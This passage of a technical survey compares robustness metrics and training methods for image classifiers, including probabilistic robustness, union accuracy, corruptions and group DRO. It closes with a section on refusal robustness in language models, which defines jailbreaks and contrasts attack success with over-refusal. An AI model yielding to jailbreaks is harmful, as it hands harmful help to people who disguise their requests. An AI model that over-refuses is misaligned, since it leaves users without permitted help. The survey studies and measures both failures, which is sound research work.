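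These results are for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 0.03. The four PR columns give average probabilistic robustness under uniform noise at that radius and at three larger ones.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | PR, 0.03 | PR, 0.08 | PR, 0.10 | PR, 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 76.19% | 61.65% | 47.07% | 3 |
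| Uniform noise | 94.17% | about 0% | 99.12% | 90.92% | 82.32% | 70.48% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | about 0% | 98.67% | 87.75% | 78.62% | 68.27% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 97.89% | 96.59% | 94.85% | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 98.13% | 97.01% | 95.46% | 160 |

PGD training beat noise and CVaR training at every radius in the table, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free". Training for probabilistic robustness did not produce adversarial robustness, since noise and CVaR training left AutoAttack accuracy at about zero.

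Training for most perturbations should have some benefit because random changes affect predictions less than worst-case changes of the same size. If a linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights is only just robust to L-infinity changes of 8/255 on an input, uniform noise would need a radius about 41 times larger to change the prediction in 1% of draws. Neural networks are not linear and their margin is much smaller, but the effect works in the same direction.

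The results also cast doubt on CVaR training itself. Robey and colleagues describe it as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, but here it took twice as long as PGD training. This CVaR network also behaves quite differently from theirs. It had 33.45% accuracy under twenty-step PGD but 0% under C&W, an attack that maximises the gap between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss. Such a large difference between two gradient attacks is a typical sign of gradient masking.

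### Which inputs to count

PRBench calculates probabilistic robustness only over test images that the network initially classified correctly, but it calculates accuracy under attack over all test images. A network can therefore score well on probabilistic robustness by classifying fewer images correctly, as long as its predictions on those images are stable. A classifier that gives every image the same label would score 100%.

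Zhang, Wang and colleagues defend leaving out misclassified images on the grounds that there is no merit in being "robustly wrong", and they treat the inclusion of these images in Robey and colleagues' code as a likely inconsistency. But Robey and colleagues' metric compares each perturbed prediction with the true label, so an image that the network consistently gets wrong already counts as a failure. One of the papers that Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite in support proposes giving misclassified inputs a robustness of zero, which is close to what Robey and colleagues' metric does and quite different from leaving them out.

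Scoring only the images a network classifies correctly is useful for studying stability separately from accuracy, but it is a poor way to compare training methods whose clean accuracies differ by ten points. Multiplying each PR figure by clean accuracy accounts for the misclassified images and gives the probability that the network classifies a random test image correctly both before and after a random perturbation. The figures below are calculated from PRBench's results; PRBench does not report them.

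| Training | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 82.4% |

Noise training leads PGD training by almost ten points at radius 0.03 and by 3.5 points at 0.08, but trails it by 3.5 points at 0.10 and 13 points at 0.12. At the radius used for training, even the standard network beats the PGD-trained one. Anyone who has already chosen adversarial training for worst-case robustness gets its improvement in probabilistic robustness with no further loss of accuracy or increase in training time. Otherwise, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about ten points, takes ten times as long, and is worthwhile only if the noise is much stronger than the noise used in training.

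On the thresholded score at ρ = 1% and radius 0.03, PRBench's PGD network scores 98.01% and its noise-trained network 94.9%. Multiplying by clean accuracy changes the scores to 82.2% and 89.4%, which puts the noise-trained network ahead. The PGD network's 82.2% is almost identical to the 82.32% that Robey and colleagues measured for their own PGD network, so the counting rule explains most of the apparent disagreement about adversarial training.

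It doesn't explain the disagreement about CVaR. The same calculation gives PRBench's CVaR network 83.2%, against 88.55% in the original paper. Plain noise training does better than CVaR in PRBench, whereas noise augmentation made almost no difference in Robey and colleagues' experiments. The two groups used the same dataset and radius but disagree about which of the two dedicated methods works, so implementation details probably matter more than either paper suggests.

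The radius at which PGD training overtakes noise training also depends on the noise. PRBench includes a ResNet-18 trained on Gaussian noise, with 93.32% clean accuracy. On uniform noise, its products are 92.8%, 89.8%, 86.0% and 79.6%, so it leads PGD training at the first three radii and roughly ties with it at 0.12. On Gaussian noise, it leads at 0.03 and 0.08 and trails at the two larger radii. PRBench also compares the methods on CIFAR-10 using five vision transformers, a newer type of image network. By the same product, uniform-noise training leads PGD training at all four radii on four of them. On the fifth, it trails only at 0.12, by less than half a point.

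Networks trained on random noise also lose less of their robustness on new images. For PGD training, accuracy under twenty-step PGD was 25 points higher on the training images than on test images, which is the robust overfitting described earlier. The gap in probabilistic robustness at radius 0.03 was 11.4 points for PGD training, 4.8 for noise training and 3.9 for CVaR. These gaps must include misclassified images, because a training score cannot be 11.4 points higher than a test score of 99.63%. PRBench therefore appears to exclude misclassified images from its scores but include them in its gaps.

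Zhang, Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Their upper bound on the gap for adversarial training has a term that does not vanish as the training set grows, and their bound for CVaR training has no such term. Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove which gap is smaller, so the measurements are better evidence.

### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues cautiously propose from their results that there may be little practical need for separate methods for probabilistic robustness. KL-PGD, one of PRBench's own variants, supports this view for AT-PR. It finds adversarial examples with the loss that TRADES uses, then trains on them with ordinary cross-entropy. It reached 87.55% clean accuracy and 44.77% AutoAttack accuracy, both higher than AT-PR's, and took 27 seconds per epoch, while AT-PR took 160. Its products are also higher at all four radii. The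 case against plain noise training is much weaker, because noise training has the advantage whenever the noise is mild and no attacker is involved.

Two of PRBench's contributors have since helped develop a dedicated method, described in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026). It generates adversarial examples by a random walk that drifts towards high loss while staying near the original image. Examples with extreme losses then get slightly less weight in training, so that rare worst cases influence the network less.

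They justify the method with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, stated in terms of the distance between two probability distributions. Most of the terms cancel, and the bound reduces to

PR ≥ 1 − (mean loss under random noise) / (smallest loss at any failing perturbation)

A misclassified point gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. If the mean loss under noise is 0.07, no more than about 10% of perturbations can fail. The bound is valid, but improving it means lowering the mean loss under random noise, which noise augmentation already does. The paper's convergence theorem also shows that, with enough examples per image, the weighted training gradient approaches the gradient of this mean loss.

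The practical version instead generates one example per image and weights each in proportion to exp(−β × loss), with 0.001 given as an example value of β. At that value, an example with a loss of 10 gets only 1% less weight than one with a loss of zero, so the procedure is very close to unweighted adversarial training with a different attack. Removing the weights lowered probabilistic robustness at radius 0.20 from 67.12% to 63.98% in one experiment and made almost no difference in another. Weights this close to equal could hardly explain a three-point drop, which seems more likely to come from a larger β or ordinary variation between training runs.

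Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir compared the method with AT-PR and several kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using two architectures and radii from 0.10 to 0.20. The method had the highest probabilistic robustness in all 16 comparisons. Its accuracy under PGD was 5 to 15 points lower than with PGD training, a loss they accept as a consequence of focusing less on the worst case.

Their scores evidently also leave out misclassified images, since a ResNet-18 with 82.44% clean accuracy has a probabilistic robustness of 95.53%. Multiplying by clean accuracy changes the ranking here too. At 0.10 and 0.12, clean logit pairing becomes the best method in all four combinations of dataset and architecture. It is an older form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked version. At 0.20, the new method still leads in all four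 combinations, by 0.9 to 2.6 points.

That is modest evidence that a dedicated method can beat existing adversarial training when the noise is very strong. It does not show whether this holds for milder noise, and the comparison includes neither noise augmentation nor CVaR training. Omitting noise augmentation matters more, because it needs the least compute of the available methods and directly minimises the quantity in the new method's bound.

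## Several perturbation types, natural shifts and subgroups

Robust accuracy, certified accuracy and probabilistic robustness each assume one type of perturbation, up to a fixed size, and they usually average over all inputs. An attacker can switch to another norm or a larger radius. Fog and worn cameras change images in ways that no norm describes well, and a model with a good average can still fail on most inputs from one group of people.

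### Union accuracy

Union accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every one of several perturbation sets. It is the natural metric when an attacker can choose the type of perturbation separately for each input, because the attacker needs only one type to succeed.

A model's scores on the individual perturbation types only loosely limit what its union accuracy can be. Suppose a model has 70% robust accuracy against L-infinity changes, 80% against L2 changes and 75% against a third type. Union accuracy can't exceed 70%, and it equals 70% only if every input that fails under the other two types also fails under L-infinity changes. If no input fails under more than one type, the failures of 30%, 20% and 25% add up to 75%, and union accuracy is 25%. The average over the three types is 75% in both cases. To measure union accuracy, testers therefore have to run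 every attack on every image and count an image as a failure if any attack succeeds.

The third type is often the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L1 radius of 12 lets an attacker change 12 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values from zero to full brightness. An L-infinity radius of 0.03 rules out changes that large but lets the attacker change every value by 0.03, which gives an L1 norm of about 92.

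In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that the two requirements can contradict each other. In their example, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label with a fixed probability, say 90%. Each of many weak features is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted slightly towards the label. With 10,000 weak features and means of ±0.02, their sum has a mean of ±200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

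An L-infinity attacker with a radius of 0.04 can shift every weak feature towards the wrong class. This moves the mean of their sum from 200 to −200 and lowers the accuracy of a classifier that uses the sum to 2.3%, but it barely changes the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a radius of 2 can flip the strong feature, which makes a classifier that relies on it fail, but can move the sum by only 2.

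No classifier can do well against both attacks on this distribution. After the L-infinity attack, a positive input has a strong feature that is usually +1 and weak features that lean towards −1. A negative input looks exactly the same after the L1 attack flips its strong feature, so any label a classifier gives such inputs is wrong for one of the two classes. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They also caution that results on such simple distributions don't necessarily mean adversarial examples are inevitable on real data.

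### Training on several norms

Tramèr and Boneh extend adversarial training in two ways. Their "max" strategy runs a separate attack for each perturbation type and trains on the adversarial example with the highest loss. Their "avg" strategy trains on all the adversarial examples and averages the losses. The max strategy corresponds to union accuracy, and the avg strategy to the average of the individual scores. In both cases, the computation needed for the attacks grows in proportion to the number of types.

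They tested both on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity radius of 4/255 and an L1 radius of 2000/255, or about 7.8. A network trained only on L-infinity changes had 71.0% accuracy against those changes but a union accuracy of 16.4%. A network trained only on L1 changes had 66.2% accuracy against those changes and a union accuracy of 53.1%. The avg strategy reached a union accuracy of 59.4% and the max strategy 61.1%. A single network that matched both specialists on their own types could have reached at most 66.2%, so the measured trade-off is about five points, far milder than in the theorem.

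Both multi-norm networks classified all their training images correctly, so the trade-off appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may memorise more because they do not learn features that resist both attacks.

Robustness to L-infinity changes can also conflict with robustness to rotations and shifts. The L-infinity network's union accuracy fell to 8.7% when the second type was a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to three pixels. A network trained on rotations and shifts alone had no robustness to L-infinity changes. With the max strategy, union accuracy was 65.7%.

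On MNIST, training on all three norms failed for a different reason. Most pixels in these images are exactly zero, and the networks learned filters that ignore pixel values below about 0.3, the L-infinity radius, which blocks L-infinity attacks. An L1 or L2 attack can push a single pixel above this threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so gradients can't guide the attack there. Ordinary adversarial training had produced the gradient masking described earlier, and gradient-free attacks lowered accuracy to about 50%.

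Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, attribute part of the problem to running a separate attack for each norm. Their alternative, multi steepest descent, builds one perturbation and considers all the norms at every step:

δₚ ← projectionₚ(δ + stepₚ) for each norm p

δ ← the δₚ with the highest loss

The attack computes each candidate step from the same point. The L-infinity step moves every pixel by the same amount, the L2 step follows the gradient, and the L1 step changes only the pixels with the largest gradients. The attack projects each candidate onto the permitted ball for its norm and keeps the one with the highest loss. The next step can use a different norm, so the search can reach points that no single-norm attack would find. The result is still a permitted perturbation, because the last projection places it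 inside one of the balls.

Maini and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbation radii of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. They tested each network on 1,000 images with many attacks, including gradient-free ones, and ten random restarts.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
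| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with the L-infinity specialist, multi steepest descent had 2.2 points lower clean accuracy and 2.7 points lower L-infinity accuracy, but 31 points higher union accuracy. Its union accuracy is one point below its lowest accuracy on a single perturbation type, so nearly all the images that fail under L2 or L1 changes also fail under L-infinity changes. Tramèr and Boneh saw the same pattern and suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation. The L1 specialist resisted the L1 version of PGD fairly well, but gradient-free attacks lowered its L1 accuracy to 7.9%.

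The max strategy's union accuracy was 5.7 points lower than avg's here, although in theory max should be the best of the simple methods for that metric. On MNIST, max did better than avg, 42.1% to 34.9%, and multi steepest descent reached 58.4%. Multi steepest descent was also easier to tune on MNIST, where about 40% of its settings gave more than 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the settings for max gave more than 40%.

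More recently, *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains separate specialists and merges them. One network trains on L-infinity changes and another with the same architecture trains on L2 changes, while a third holds a running average of their parameters. After the specialists have trained separately for 75 passes through the data, the method periodically copies the average back into both to keep them similar enough to merge.

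Wang and colleagues define their "Union" score as the average of the L-infinity and L2 accuracies under AutoAttack. Tramèr and Boneh, Maini and colleagues and most others count an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under attacks in all the norms. The last two columns below give the limits on true union accuracy implied by the two individual scores. Generalist++ does not report these limits. The networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, with radii of 8/255 for L-infinity and 128/255 for L2.

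| Training | L-infinity | L2 | Reported "Union" | Lowest possible union | Highest possible union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, two norms | 46.24% | 65.09% | 55.67% | 11.3% | 46.2% |
| Multi steepest descent | 46.08% | 58.97% | 52.53% | 5.1% | 46.1% |
| RMC | 48.32% | 55.57% | 51.95% | 3.9% | 48.3% |

The reported score of 55.67% is more than nine points above the highest union accuracy the network could have. If failures overlap as much as in Maini and colleagues' experiment, RMC, an earlier multi-norm method, would instead have the highest union accuracy, and Generalist's lead over multi steepest descent would nearly disappear. On a wider network, Generalist had the best score against each norm, 53.3% and 68.1%, so its advantage there is more likely to hold under the usual definition. Its clean accuracy of 86.9% on the ResNet-18 is also four points higher than multi steepest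 descent's.

Union accuracy assumes that the attacker uses only one type of perturbation per image. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who combines two types at reduced strength, such as half the permitted rotation and half the permitted L-infinity change. For a linear classifier, mixing two norms does not help the attacker. In the earlier worked example, a radius of 0.5 lowered the score by 2.0 in the L-infinity norm and 1.58 in the L2 norm, so half of each lowers it by only 1.79. On CIFAR-10, mixing L-infinity and L1 changes lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh treat this mixed attack as no stronger than choosing one norm, which slightly understates its effect. Mixing L-infinity changes with rotations lowered accuracy clearly more, from 65.7% to 56.0%.

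### Training at one radius and testing at another

A mismatch in perturbation size between training and testing can matter as much as a mismatch in norm. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at five L-infinity radii and tested each one at all five under twenty-step PGD.

| Training radius | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
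|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| Random, from these five | 87.59% | 83.78% | 78.58% | 67.01% | 39.21% |

At every test radius except 4/255, the best of the five specialists is the network trained at that radius. At 4/255, the network trained at 8/255 is 0.2 points better. Underestimating the test radius loses more accuracy than overestimating it. A network trained at 8/255 but tested at 1/255 scores 6.5 points below the 1/255 specialist, whereas one trained at 1/255 but tested at 8/255 scores 22.6 points below the 8/255 specialist. Training at the smallest radius, 1/255, gains by far the most robustness relative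 to the clean accuracy lost. It lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises accuracy at 2/255 from 8.9% to 76.8%.

Instead of keeping five networks, Hou and Liu propose the Threat Conditional Network (TCN), a single network that takes the radius as an additional input. A small component converts the radius into a scale and an offset for each channel of features, so the network can behave differently at different radii with the same parameters. This component increases the parameter count by 4.6%. Training draws a radius at random for each example, with extra probability on zero.

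When Hou and Liu gave TCN the test radius, it scored 93.85% on clean images and 87.46%, 80.49%, 66.36% and 45.16% at the four larger radii. It beat the matching specialist everywhere except on clean images. But each figure comes from a different setting, and a deployed system usually can't tell how far an attacker has moved an image. With the setting at zero, TCN scored 93.85% on clean images but 11.68% at 8/255. With the setting fixed at 8/255, it scored 87.44% on clean images and 45.16% at 8/255. The last pair is the fair comparison for an engineer who can't detect attacks, and it still beats the ordinary network trained at 8/255, by 3.4 points on clean images and 2.1 points at 8/255. Hou and Liu acknowledge that TCN needs the threat level as an input and leave estimating it to future work.

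But the baseline may be too weak. Hou and Liu trained every network for 200 passes, cutting the learning rate after 100 and 150, a schedule much like those on which Rice and colleagues saw robust accuracy decline. Hou and Liu's ordinary network scored 43.1%, about ten points below the early-stopped result Rice and colleagues reported for a small residual network. Varying the radius may help TCN partly by reducing this overfitting.

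TCN also failed to match the specialists on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset. With a wide network, it reached 21.82% accuracy at 8/255 even when given the correct radius, while ordinary adversarial training at that radius reached 39.61%. At 4/255 it trailed by more than five points. The claim that TCN matches or surpasses a full set of specialists therefore holds on CIFAR-10 but only partly elsewhere.

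Text classifiers show the same pattern of specialization. Hou and Liu trained news classifiers against an attack that replaces words, with a threshold for how different each replacement may be. Under the attack at its loosest threshold, the classifier trained at that threshold had 23.3% accuracy, compared with 19.8% for TCN and 7.9% for the ordinary classifier.

### Adding new attacks to a trained model

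Someone may publish a new attack after a model is in use. Retraining from scratch on every known attack is slow, so engineers may prefer to fine-tune the existing model, but fine-tuning on the new attack can undo the model's robustness to the old ones.

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) started with a CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 changes of radius 0.5. They then fine-tuned it for ten passes using only StAdv, an attack that warps an image by moving its pixels slightly. Accuracy against StAdv rose from 2.1% to 54.5%, but accuracy against L2 changes fell from 69.7% to 45.5%.

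Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss, both in the original training and in fine-tuning. The penalty is the largest Euclidean distance that an attack can move the logits away from their values on the clean image. It resembles TRADES, which measures the disagreement between class probabilities instead. Dai and colleagues justify it with a bound on how much the average losses under two attacks can differ:

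difference in loss ≤ M × average(d₁ + d₂) + sampling error

Here d₁ and d₂ are the largest distances that the first and second attacks can move the logits, and M limits how quickly the loss can change with the logits. If one attack moves the logits by at most 2 and the other by at most 3, the two attacked outputs are at most 5 apart. But training on the first attack directly reduces only d₁, so the bound doesn't guarantee robustness to a different attack that moves the logits far.

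In the experiment, L2 accuracy with the penalty fell only from 69.8% to 62.2% during fine-tuning on StAdv, and StAdv accuracy reached 61.5%. Even before fine-tuning, the penalty raised StAdv accuracy from 2.1% to 48.2%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points and roughly doubled the initial training time.

Dai and colleagues then added L-infinity changes of radius 8/255 and ReColor, an attack that shifts an image's colours. When they fine-tuned on only the newest attack, final union accuracy over the four attacks was 2.5% without the penalty and 19.2% with it, so a penalty can't replace training on the old attacks. Better strategies train on both old and new attacks. One draws an attack for each batch, favouring those on which the network currently does badly. Another, the max strategy, runs all of them.

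| Training for four attacks | Clean | Average over attacks | Union | Total hours | Hours for last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, max | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 | – |
| From scratch, random attack per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 | – |
| Fine-tuning, max, no penalty | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 26.8 | 8.5 |
| Fine-tuning, sampled attacks, no penalty | 86.6% | 54.4% | 29.4% | 15.7 | 2.3 |
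| Fine-tuning, sampled attacks, with penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 | 3.4 |

Dai and colleagues emphasise that their regularised method beats training from scratch on average accuracy, but the max strategy from scratch is 2.5 points higher on union accuracy. Fine-tuning with max and no penalty also reaches higher union accuracy, in almost the same total time across all stages. The benefit of the penalty is that most of the time it takes falls in the initial training, so the last update takes 3.4 hours instead of 8.5. That is valuable if a vulnerable system is already running. On CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch did better than fine-tuning.

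Resistance to unanticipated attacks remains poor. Dai and colleagues tested networks trained on a single norm against 12 attack types, including adversarial versions of snow, JPEG compression and wood grain. Without a regularisation penalty, union accuracy was 0.1% after L2 training and 1.3% after L-infinity training. The best regulariser tested raised union accuracy to 8.4% but lowered clean accuracy by more than seven points.

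### Natural corruptions

Snow and compression also degrade images, with no attacker involved. The standard benchmark for such corruptions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet test images, including noise, blur, fog, snow and changes in contrast, each at five severity levels. The corruptions don't depend on the model, so testing doesn't require running an attack.

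Some corruptions are much harder than others, and a plain average would let the hardest ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The corruption error for one type c is:

CE(c) = (sum of the model's error rates over the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates)

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages the corruption error over the 15 types. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. Suppose a model's error rates are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% as fog thickens, and AlexNet's are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. The sums are 250 and 395, so the model's corruption error for fog is 250/395, or 63%.

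A model can get a lower mCE by being more accurate on clean images. Relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting each network's clean error from every term. If the clean error is 24% for the model and 44% for AlexNet, the sums shrink to 130 and 175, and the ratio rises to 74%. The model is better than AlexNet in fog, but much of its advantage is already present on clean images. Like any average, mCE can also hide a failure on one type of corruption, so a developer of road vehicles should check the fog score separately.

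Adversarial training makes models more robust to some corruptions and less robust to others. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained the difference by splitting images into spatial frequencies. High frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next, such as grain and sharp edges, while low frequencies are gradual changes across the image. In the paper's experiments, adversarial training and augmentation with Gaussian noise both improved robustness to corruptions that mostly affect high frequencies, such as noise and blur, and reduced robustness to those that mostly affect low frequencies, such as fog and reduced contrast.

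A plausible reason is that noise and small adversarial changes make fine detail unreliable, so a network trained on them learns to rely on the broad pattern instead, which fog removes. Yin and colleagues concluded that augmentation should be more varied. AutoAugment, which applies many kinds of transformation, did better across corruptions than training with noise alone.

AugMix follows the same idea by blending several randomly transformed copies of an image. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres (2024) compared it with adversarial training on photographs of house numbers in *Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift (Student Abstract)*. They trained small networks on dark images and tested them on brighter ones, with five runs per method. Model-based adversarial training, in the last row, uses a second network that has learned how brightness varies, and searches that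 network's settings for the variation with the highest loss.

| Training | No shift | Small shift | Large shift | Calibration error, large shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 67.4% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 8/255 | 89.4% | 75.6% | 50.7% | 36.2% |
| Random brightness changes | 87.3% | 86.6% | 77.7% | 19.0% |
| AugMix | 88.9% | 86.9% | 82.6% | 7.8% |
| Model-based adversarial | 87.7% | 85.9% | 80.3% | 5.5% |

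Adversarial training gained about six points over ordinary training under the large shift, which is within the variation between runs. AugMix gained 38 points with no loss on unshifted images. It also had a much lower calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The ordinarily trained networks were wrong on more than half of the brightest images but remained confident.

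The comparison favours augmentation, because Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used the same brightness transformation to augment the training images and to create the test images. It shows how much a developer gains by knowing which shift to expect, but gives little evidence about unexpected shifts. The experiment is also small. Still, an attack confined to changes of 8/255 doesn't produce images that resemble a brighter photograph, so there was little reason to expect adversarial training to do well.

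### Worst-group accuracy

Sometimes the kinds of images stay the same, but the mix of people or situations in them changes. If a model does badly on a rare group, its overall accuracy drops when the group becomes more common. Worst-group accuracy guards against this because it doesn't depend on how common each group is.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains for it directly. It replaces the average loss over all examples with the average loss in the worst group:

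min_θ max_g E[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) | group g ]

This has the same form as adversarial training, except that the inner maximum is over groups instead of perturbations. That maximum is easy to compute because there are usually only a few groups. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, multiplies it by the exponential of the step size times the group's current loss, and rescales the weights to sum to one. If two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and the step size is 0.1, the weights become 47.5% and 52.5%. The second group's weight keeps growing until its loss is no longer higher than the first group's.

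Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO can make no difference in a large neural network that is overparameterised, meaning that it has enough parameters to fit every training example. Ordinary training already brings the training loss close to zero in every group, which leaves group DRO nothing to improve. The network still fails to generalise to new members of a rare group, because it may have memorised that group's training examples.

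One of their tasks was to tell whether celebrities in photographs have blond hair. Few of the blond people in the training data are men, so a network can do well on average by using gender as a clue. The table gives accuracy with ordinary training and with group DRO.

| Training | Regularisation | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | standard | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
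| Group DRO | standard | 94.7% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary | strong L2 penalty | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO | strong L2 penalty | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.7% |

A strong penalty on the size of the weights prevents the network from fitting every example, so it loses some accuracy, and the training objective determines on which examples. Ordinary training loses accuracy on blond men, because they are few. Group DRO keeps accuracy on them higher, but its average accuracy is 1.3 points lower than that of ordinary training with standard regularisation. Neither the penalty nor group DRO works alone. Stopping training early had a similar effect to the penalty, since it also keeps the network from memorising the rare group.

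The result was less stark on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% even with standard regularisation, and to 84.6% with the strong penalty.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, which developers may not have or may not be allowed to collect. It also protects only the groups that someone has defined. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed that a method that needs group labels for only a small set of examples can do comparably well. They trained a network in the ordinary way and then retrained only its last layer on that small set, which had the same number of examples from each group. This suggests that ordinary training often learns the right features but gives them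 too little weight.

### Accuracy gaps between classes

The same problem arises when the groups are classes, and adversarial training makes it worse. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD. The model had 93% clean and 67% robust accuracy on cars, but only 65% and 17% on cats. The dataset has as many images of cats as of cars, and they found no comparable disparity with ordinary training.

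A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions. The compact class is centred at −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class is centred at 3 with a standard deviation of 2. An attacker can move any input by 1. The table compares three places to put the boundary between the classes, listing the compact class's error first.

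| Boundary | What it minimises | Clean errors | Robust errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.78 | average clean error | 1.3% / 3.0% | 11.0% / 8.3% |
| −0.34 | average robust error | 0.4% / 4.7% | 4.8% / 12.1% |
| −0.67 | the worse class's robust error | 1.0% / 3.3% | 9.1% / 9.1% |

Training for average robust error moves the boundary towards the spread-out class. Many inputs of the compact class are just close enough to the boundary for an attack to succeed, so a small shift protects many of them and makes fewer inputs of the spread-out class vulnerable. The gap in clean error between the two classes grows from 1.6 to 4.4 points, and the gap in robust error is 7.3 points.

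Applying the group DRO objective to the classes gives the boundary in the last row, which lowers the worse class's robust error from 12.1% to 9.1% but raises the average robust error from 8.5% to 9.1%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the classes. It hardly matters for cats and cars, but a medical classifier with 67% robust accuracy on a harmless condition and 17% on a dangerous one could meet a requirement that specifies only average robust accuracy.

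## Refusal robustness in language models

The metrics described so far apply to classifiers. A large language model returns free text instead of a label, and developers train it to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Refusal robustness is the extent to which the model keeps refusing harmful requests when people reword or disguise them. Researchers call a prompt written to get past a refusal a jailbreak.

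A norm ball doesn't describe changes to a prompt well, because language models read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), and there is no small step from one token to another as there is between two shades of grey. The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while a paraphrase can change every token and keep the meaning. A metric can limit the attacker, for example to adding 20 tokens to a fixed request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that limit still allows about 10⁹⁰ different prompts, and a real attacker can ignore it and write anything.

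Failure is also harder to define for refusals than for image classification. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after each pixel value changes by up to 8/255, so the correct label is known in advance. A harmful request may become harmless when it is reworded. If it stays harmful, the model may refuse, give a vague summary of public facts or provide usable instructions. Someone has to judge which replies count as failures.

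### Attack success and over-refusal

The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model complies with, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) want both rates to be low but describe them as in tension.

The attack success rate is informative only alongside the over-refusal rate. A program that replies "Sorry, I can't help" to every message has an attack success rate of zero against any attack. Only its over-refusal rate of 100% shows that it is as useless as a classifier that gives every image the same label.

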